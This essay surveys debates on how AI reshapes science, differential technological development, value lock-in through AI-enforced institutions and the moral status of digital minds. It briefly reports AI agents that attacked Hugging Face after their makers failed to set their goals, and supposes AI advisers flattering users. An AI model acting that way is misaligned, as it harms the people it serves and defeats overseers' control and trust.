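When a machine chooses its own research topics, the cost of checking results will probably weigh heavily. Tomašev and colleagues argue that as new hypotheses become very easy to generate, the scarce resource is the means to test them. Suppose one idea in a hundred works in each of two fields. If a test costs $10 in the first field and $100,000 in the second, each success costs $1,000 and $10 million respectively. A system choosing on cost and value would pick the first field unless a success in the second were worth 10,000 times as much. Cheaper testing is also one reason mathematics has moved faster than laboratory science.

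These costs can rise as well as fall over time. Reading a human genome has become cheaper by several orders of magnitude, but the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years after inflation. AI could make trials harder to run if it finds treatments that suit ever smaller groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to recruit from.

Data matter for a similar reason, because a model can learn only from what someone has measured or simulated. Who pays for the computing also matters. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) predicts that as research is automated, decisions about how to allocate computing power will increasingly determine which applications advance. In an early example, OpenAI staff moved agents from other famous problems to the Navier–Stokes equations. When the number of chips is fixed, running agents on a profitable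 product or a weapon leaves less computing power for research on diseases of poor countries.

None of this favours protective technologies. Pandemics, for example, are rare, so there is little data on how to stop them early, and a prevention system may run for years before anyone finds out whether it works. The people it saves won't know that it saved them, so they won't know it was worth paying for.

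### How AI narrows the topics scientists study

There is already some evidence that AI steers research towards certain topics. Some of it comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The study used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that relied on AI. Another model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The study then sampled papers with and without AI and measured the diameter of the region each sample covered.

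The region was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers, and this held in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another, which suggests that many scientists work on the same popular topics without building on each other's results.

The 4.63 per cent figure compares two groups of papers. AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, so AI cannot have narrowed natural science as a whole by that much. Most of the data also come from older kinds of machine learning. But *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), a separate study of 227 million works from 46 fields, also found that research using AI concentrates on fewer topics.

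The likely cause is that AI works best where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues found that where scientists used AI was closely related to the availability of data, but almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. A geologist who wants to know how the first oceans formed has very few rocks from that time, so she might switch to landslides, for which there are millions of satellite images. According to Mars Hill Audio, Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for this kind of change, in which people adjust their goals to fit the technical means they have.

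That study is about people who use AI as a tool, whereas Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested agents that propose research ideas themselves. They gave the agents sets of five related papers and collected 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. On average, two ideas from the same research area were 7.5 per cent closer together than two papers by people. This happened in every field except mathematics. The agents' ideas also covered 28.5 per cent of the following year's most common keywords, while later human papers that cited the same starting papers covered 36.5 per cent.

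Four of the five models were small ones that anyone can download, so stronger models might do better, but the only commercial model, GPT-5.4, did worse, with ideas about 11 per cent closer together than the human papers. The test's design is a more serious problem. An idea based on five papers will tend to fall in the middle of them, just as the average of five dice varies less than a single die. The agents' ideas could therefore look less varied than individual papers even if the agents were as imaginative as people.

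Asking each agent for something original would not necessarily make their ideas more varied. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a thousand ideas can each be new and still follow a handful of templates, and that nobody will notice this by scoring them one at a time. Jimenez and colleagues worry that the problem will get worse if AI also judges grant applications and papers, because it may reward work that resembles what came before.

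AI can also have the opposite effect and draw scientists towards neglected subjects if it supplies data they lacked. In 2021 AlphaFold's developers released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that had no known structure before then with proteins that did. Basic research on the first group, which scientists had neglected, rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the second. Early drug development has not shifted towards these proteins so far.

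Better AI might widen research too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills in the gaps between things people already know. In these models, moderately capable AI makes familiar topics easier to work on, so scientists stay with them. Only very capable AI makes it worthwhile for them to explore topics further from existing knowledge. The present narrowing may therefore be temporary, but nobody knows how capable AI would have to be to reverse it.

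### Putting protection first

If money, data and computing power steer research, people can use them to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, in which societies try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. What matters is how fast protective technologies advance relative to dangerous ones, not the speed of either alone.

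Later writers have made the idea more specific. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) distinguished three kinds of technology worth speeding up: those that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it, and substitutes that offer the same benefits with less risk. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for "defensive acceleration", which favours technologies that make defence easier than attack.

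Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, apply the idea to AI and focus on speeding up protective applications, such as tools that forecast dangers, help countries negotiate or automate research on AI safety. They propose using much the same forces that already steer research. People could collect data for a protective task, write a benchmark so that machines can check their own progress on it, and persuade companies to set aside computing power. They also consider favouring safer designs for AI itself, such as agents whose workings are easier to inspect.

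Suppose an AI tool for designing viruses arrives in 2030. Doctors will use it to make vaccines, but someone could also use it to make a weapon. Suppose also that a screening system that stops companies from synthesizing dangerous DNA arrives in 2032. The chance of an attack is 3 per cent a year without screening and 0.3 per cent with it. The table shows the chance of at least one attack during the tool's first ten years.

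| What changes | Design tool | Screening | Years without protection | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2030 | 2032 | 2 | 8.1% |
| Screening comes two years sooner | 2030 | 2030 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Only the design tool waits two years | 2032 | 2032 | 0 | 3.0% |
| All research stops for two years | 2032 | 2034 | 2 | 8.1% |
| All research takes twice as long from 2028 | 2032 | 2036 | 4 | 13.1% |

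Both technologies arrive in every row, and closing the gap cuts the risk by more than half. Forethought makes this argument for small speed-ups, which may be only a few weeks or months for profitable applications. During rapid progress, even that could change whether a danger or its remedy arrives first.

### Three objections

The example assumes that someone knew in advance what both technologies would do, and people are often wrong about this. Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold, so anyone who expected it to replace those experiments would have been wrong. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the near future is easier to predict, and that some investments, such as good data, stay useful when the technology changes. Their reply is reasonable for dangers people already foresee, but it doesn't help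 with those nobody has thought of.

Most technologies can also do both good and harm. Forethought concedes that tools for coordination could help a small group seize power, or let someone make credible threats. A protective application might also speed up AI in general. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would count this as a downside, though they think the effect would be very small for something like a negotiation tool. They think it would be larger for automated research, where methods from one field can help in another. The idea can still work because technologies differ in how much they help defenders and attackers. An attacker might learn a little about what to avoid from a DNA screening system, but far less than from a tool that designs viruses.

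The remaining objection is that rivals may not cooperate. This is less of a problem for inventing protections than for using them. One laboratory can develop a system for screening DNA orders without anyone's permission, but if only nine out of ten DNA suppliers install it, an attacker can order from the tenth. Some protections, such as a vaccine or more secure software, depend much less on what rivals do because they work for whoever adopts them.

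Outside money may also be wasted on a protective product that is profitable, because companies may build it anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore recommend applications that the market neglects.

### Changing the order or slowing everything down

In the table, slowing all research, as people who worry about dangerous technology often want, does nothing or makes matters worse, because it also delays the protection. By the same arithmetic, if all research went twice as fast from 2028, the gap would shrink to one year. That is the best argument for going faster, but it only holds if people can put the protection to use just as quickly. Laws and inspections would not speed up, so the screening system might be ready in 2030 and still not be in use until 2032.

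The same fact is the best argument for slowing everything down. If research pauses for two years, legislators, regulators and companies can use the time to prepare for both technologies. A general slowdown also gives some protection against unforeseen dangers, because nobody has to identify the dangerous technology in advance. But it delays every cure and every cheaper source of energy.

A slowdown is also much harder to arrange. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that preventing a breakthrough requires everyone to hold back, because a single group can make it. If some investors refuse to pay for a profitable invention, others can take their place. Trying to stop a technology also makes opponents of the many people who sincerely want it, while almost nobody objects to better protection against pandemics. These are good reasons to start by speeding up protection, but they don't show that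 it will be enough. If the dangerous technology is ten years ahead, speeding up the protective one by a few months changes little.

Delaying only the dangerous technology until its counterpart is ready falls between these two approaches. It requires fewer people to agree than a general slowdown does, and they know what they are waiting for. Biologists did something similar in 1974 when they halted one kind of work, their DNA experiments, while they considered whether the safeguards were good enough. But Winner reports that people at their meetings often warned that high-school chemistry students might soon be able to do the same experiments.

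## Which values a technologically advanced future would serve

Even if every protective technology arrived before the danger it was meant to stop, people would still have to decide how to use all the other technologies, and their disagreements would, if anything, matter more as their capabilities grew.

Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a life go well: having pleasant experiences, getting what one wants, or having a range of goods such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. At present it rarely matters which is right. A child who recovers from malaria feels better, gets more of what she wants and can go back to school. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that the theories would have very different implications for a civilization that could design minds. Such a civilization could fill a planet with "happiness machines" that feel bliss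 but have no friends and nothing to strive for. This might be the best possible use of the planet under the first theory, but under the third it could waste nearly all of the planet's potential value.

### Reflection, drift and selection

People sometimes revise their values for reasons, which is called reflection. Values can also drift, changing without anyone deciding that they should. Under selection, some values become more common because the people or machines that hold them multiply faster than the rest, even if nobody's values change.

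Family size has changed through drift. American women had more than four children on average until the late nineteenth century. Families then became smaller, though no philosopher or parliament decided that they should. If a world is better the more happy people it contains, this decline was an enormous loss. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) estimates that the United States would have over a billion people today if the average had never fallen below four children.

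The Hutterites, a Christian group that opposes birth control, show how selection works. Bostrom (2009) cites a 1985 figure of nine children per woman, and the group kept growing even though many members left. If half of each couple's nine children left, an average of 4.5 would remain to replace two parents, so the group would still more than double every generation.

It is often hard to tell afterwards why a society's values changed. In 1890, after intense pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of it. The spread of liberal values is harder to explain. They may have spread because people found good reasons for them, because liberal countries won the wars, or because industrial economies rewarded societies that held them. In the last case, the reward could disappear once human labour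 has no economic value.

Bostrom worries most about selection. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. For example, one kind of digital worker might spend some of its income on music and friends and grow in number by 9 per cent a year, while another spends everything on making more workers like itself and grows by 10 per cent. If the two kinds start out equal in number and no worker is persuaded to change its spending, the second outnumbers the first by more than 9,000 to one after a thousand years.

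Bostrom concludes that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changes which traits help future beings multiply. In this example, a tax that cut the friendless workers' growth rate by a percentage point would be enough. But it would have to apply everywhere, since workers in an untaxed country would eventually outnumber all the others.

Selection might also favour patience, because people who save for the distant future get richer than people who don't. People who care about future generations have a reason to save, but so do people with selfish long-term goals, such as covering as many planets as possible with monuments to themselves.

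The economist Robin Hanson worries less about competition than about attempts to control it. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much or will in the future. He suspects that many people want to limit competition because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. MacAskill writes in the book that higher fertility or faster growth does not make a society morally superior. This is compatible with Hanson's explanation of why values spread, because MacAskill is asking which values deserve to.

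### How an institution could keep its values

Lock-in would end all this change. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if an observer would be notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and much less uncertain afterwards. For example, if ten ideologies each had a 10 per cent chance of eventually ruling the world, and a war raised one ideology's chance to 95 per cent, the war locked that ideology in, even if it took another century to prevail.

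MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, restates an earlier argument that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a constitution indefinitely. In its example, a single dominant power that wants to do this trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it.

The first step is to store the values in an AI. Human rulers die, and their successors think differently, but an AI consists of numbers that its owners can copy exactly and keep in many places. Hanson replies that immortality has never guaranteed stable values. Firms and cities can last for centuries, but their values change, and software "consistently rots" although it never dies. Much of that rot comes from changes in the surrounding hardware and programs. A world government could prevent those changes by preserving the old machines too, but it would have more trouble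 keeping an AI's values stable if the AI keeps learning.

The second step is error correction. Suppose the AI takes up a trillion bits and 21 copies of each bit are stored. Each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping in a given year, and once a year a program compares the copies and resets them all to the majority value. If the copies fail independently, the chance that even one bit comes out wrong over a billion years is about one in three million.

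Protecting the goals of a mind that learns is much harder than protecting a file. Hanson doubts that an AI's values will be stored in a separate part that stays fixed while everything else improves. The institution could instead periodically reload the original AI and have it examine its successors. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. But the original AI, like the ghosts, would face questions it had never considered, such as whether a digital person who makes a thousand copies of herself gets a thousand votes under a constitution that gives every person one. It would answer consistently, but its makers might have hated the answer.

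To enforce the constitution, the power next makes all its police and military robots loyal to it and has them stop anyone from building disloyal ones. This assumes that its engineers can give an AI exactly the goals they intend, which OpenAI could not do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If the engineers made a mistake, every robot could share it and the backups would preserve it, so the world might end up locked into goals nobody chose.

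The last step is that no outside rival could conquer the institution. Hanson thinks only a single AI that got far ahead of everyone else could gain so much power, and he is sceptical that this will happen. It is easy to imagine immortals competing with each other instead. MacAskill answers that rivals could also keep their relations fixed through a treaty enforced by AI, provided each could inspect the other's machines. And if defence became much easier than attack, each power could keep what it had. He thinks star systems might be that easy to defend, so whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely.

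Hanson adds that any ruler of the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed.

Rulers would not need all four steps at once. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". How long the government lasts depends on whether its risk of falling shrinks with each stage. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per stage, the government is sure to fall eventually, though it has a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 stages, or about ten million years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the government has an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

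Storage and error correction are ordinary engineering, so the case for lock-in depends on the other two steps and on whether a learning AI can keep its goals. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century, and described his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

### How small the target is

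If someone's values might last for millions of years, it matters how good a future those values would produce. *Better Futures*, MacAskill's 2025 essay series, compares reaching an excellent future to sailing to an island. *No Easy Eutopia* asks how big the island is, meaning how wide a range of possible futures would be excellent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction is worth 0, and the best future that people could realistically achieve is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 "near-best".

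MacAskill and Moorhouse call one candidate common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and machines hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse list many ways this future could fall short, though it seems absurd to deny that it is mostly great. It might be far too small, since people could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value rises in proportion to the resources well used, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of what was possible. People in the common-sense utopia might also have banned the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or they might all be too much alike.

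One model treats a future's value as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, to show how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth has an average score of 0.81 but a value of 0.05. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value in the range, the average future is worth about 0.03. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent reach half that value.

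The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably be wise about other things too. If the factors always had the same score, about 13 per cent of futures, rather than 1.5 per cent, would get at least halfway to the best.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also faults the model because a product of positive numbers can never represent a future worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two of them would multiply to a positive value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left out futures worse than extinction to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them very unlikely.

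One could also hold that value has a ceiling, so that a single flourishing galaxy might be nearly as good as billions. But on many such views a great future is still hard to reach, because a small share of bad things can cancel most of the good. Suppose good things and bad things each have a ceiling of the same height, and one galaxy's worth is enough to get close to either. Then if one galaxy in 20 billion were full of misery, it would cancel nearly all the good in the others. On one natural version, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that a future fails to be mostly great if even one part in 10^22 of its resources goes to bad things. They think the views that avoid this, by subtracting the bad from the good before applying a ceiling, have serious problems of their own.

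The measure implies that if common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, people should prefer a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of extinction and a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would see this as a reason to distrust the measure. Moorhouse concedes in the discussion thread that expressing value as a fraction of the best can make a future sound barren even if it would be far better than any time in history.

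### Whether people would agree on where to go

Even if only a narrow range of futures would be good, people could reach one if they knew what a good future was and wanted to bring it about. *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether most people with power would come to the right view of what makes a future good and want to act on it.

People already seem to agree on the value of many things, such as health, wealth and freedom. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is mainly because those things are useful for almost any purpose. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may end up much further apart after they do more.

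Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, they may well be so strange that people would refuse to act on them, or even to learn them. If there are no such truths, people who start with different intuitions have no reason to arrive at the same values. Even two people who cared only about pleasure would have to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences is the most pleasant, and what sort of brain produces it most efficiently.

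The second half of the dilemma works only if the target is tiny. People who would be content with any of a thousand kinds of happy society don't have to agree on the best brain. The first half depends on a guess about how strange moral truth would be. People often resist moral conclusions that require them to give something up, though they did eventually abolish slavery in most of the world.

Superintelligent advisers could settle factual disputes and point out mistakes in reasoning, but they can't make anyone want the advice. Most politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose AI advisers the same way. Moorhouse adds that moral reasoning is hard to train because people disagree about what counts as good, so an AI might learn to tell people what they want to hear.

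Billionaires so far give away only a small part of what their wealth could earn. They own about $16 trillion, which at a return of 5 per cent would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that. Far richer people might be more generous, since one person can use only so much, but some might have desires without limit, such as owning ever more galaxies, and never feel that they had enough.

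### What bargaining could achieve

People who never come to agree on values can still trade. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob hates litter, she can agree to stop littering if he starts recycling, and both will think the world has improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about such trades than about agreement.

Trade works best when people want different things. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 want a common-sense utopia and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while the remaining one wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority can keep our galaxy and let the minority have the other 20 billion or so galaxies, which gives each side nearly everything it wanted. Some goods can also serve two views at once. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could jointly create beings who are both blissful and wise.

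Trade works badly when everyone wants as many galaxies as possible for different purposes. Each galaxy that one side gives up is a real loss to it, so a minority with a thousandth of the resources gets little more than a thousandth of the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be more common among people with such boundless aims than in the population as a whole, perhaps ten times as common.

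Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture many of them unless he hands over his resources. Bob is worse off whether or not he gives in. If suffering counts for more than happiness, even a small number of carried-out threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Concentration of power would also hurt trade, because people without power would have nothing to offer in exchange for what they value.

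In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and he later settled on 5 to 10 per cent. The change shows how much of his remaining hope depends on compromise, though nobody could defend such figures in detail.

One contributor to the discussion thread accepts that the best futures are a small target and asks why anyone should aim for them. If society will probably miss, it might do better to improve itself so that it reliably moves towards better futures. The two approaches overlap, since fair bargaining and protection from threats would help with both. They conflict when reaching the best future means giving up a safe and very good one, as in a gamble that risks extinction.

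### A long reflection

Most of these errors would matter less if people could correct them later. *What We Owe the Future* therefore proposes a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good society would be. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or spreading to other stars.

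An agreement to wait would be hard to maintain. If star systems are easy to defend, the first group to break the agreement could gain territory that nobody could ever take back. Every launch site would have to be watched for as long as the debate lasted. Even a 5 per cent chance of collapse in any century would mean a 40 per cent chance of collapse within a thousand years.

A long pause could also be unfair, because people whom the existing order treats badly would live and die under it while more comfortable people debated for centuries. The proposal does not require anyone to postpone medicine or social reform, which removes part of the objection. But the people with the most power when the pause begins would probably decide which changes count as irreversible.

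Hanson's more fundamental objection is that any authority strong enough to hold back competition for centuries would be strong enough to make its own values permanent, and he complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger. MacAskill does recognize what he calls the "lock-in paradox", that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. But that still leaves the problem of how to make the authority step down.

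MacAskill's later idea of "viatopia" is a less demanding goal. *Why viatopia is important* defines it as a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares it with the American Constitutional Convention, which locked in a way of making decisions and left room for experiments. The example also shows a risk, since the delegates protected slavery, which took a civil war to end.

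People also disagree about when to stop and think. A contributor to the discussion thread wants to pause AI now to gain time for moral philosophy. The reply is that a pause in two years could plausibly do ten times as much good, because AI would then be able to help with the philosophy.

### Leaving the direction open

All these proposals assume that a best future exists, even if nobody knows yet what it is. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects that assumption. It criticizes MacAskill's later "saturation view", published in April 2026, under which each additional life of the same kind adds less value, so a universe full of copies of one excellent life would be worth less than a universe full of varied lives.

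Cosmos Institute agrees about the copies but thinks MacAskill has misunderstood why variety matters. It follows John Stuart Mill, who argued that nobody can work out in advance which way of life will suit a person, so societies learn what is worth wanting through "experiments in living". It also cites Karl Popper's point that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. Ranking all possible futures requires assumptions about what their inhabitants will discover and come to value.

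Popper's point is a strong argument against choosing a final design now, but not against MacAskill's wish to keep options open, which rests on much the same ignorance. A society without a goal still needs rules, and somebody has to stop the largest group from forbidding other people's experiments. Without such protection, selection could eliminate the variety that Mill valued, as it did with the music-loving workers. Experiments in living also teach people little about the interests of those who cannot report how the experiment went, such as chickens in factory farms, and people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day.

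### If AI systems have interests of their own

Future AI systems might be in the chickens' position. If they can suffer, or be better or worse off, then the values a future serves depend partly on how it treats them, and they could vastly outnumber people. The question of whether they have interests would affect almost everything else, and this is clear even without settling whether present systems do.

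*No Easy Eutopia* describes how a society could go wrong by giving digital minds too few rights or too many. If people own digital minds as they now own software, those minds might have far worse lives than they could have had, even if they never suffered. Switching one off might kill it, and owning one might be wrong even if it enjoyed its work. But if every digital mind had a vote, humans would soon be a minority. A population of a million digital minds that doubled every year would exceed ten billion within 14 years. People who think human values are especially important might regard the result as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

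Moorhouse describes a related split in the discussion thread. Some people hold what he calls a "humanity forever" view, that a great future must remain recognizably human. Others hope for worthy successors with quite different values. Both groups want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they could disagree profoundly about what should come next.

Oppressed groups have often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Engineers could design digital minds that never complain and sincerely enjoy serving, so moral progress might not happen this way for them. Bargaining could help somewhat, because if treating digital minds well costs little, even a small minority of people who care about them could pay the rest to do it.

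Designing minds would also make elections and debates less reliable ways of finding out what is good. MacAskill expects that a dictator with this technology would not need to spy on anyone, because the population could consist of beings designed to love the regime. A democracy would have a similar problem if a political party could commission ten million voters who sincerely shared its views. The other parties would have to object to the voters' existence, because the votes would have been counted correctly.
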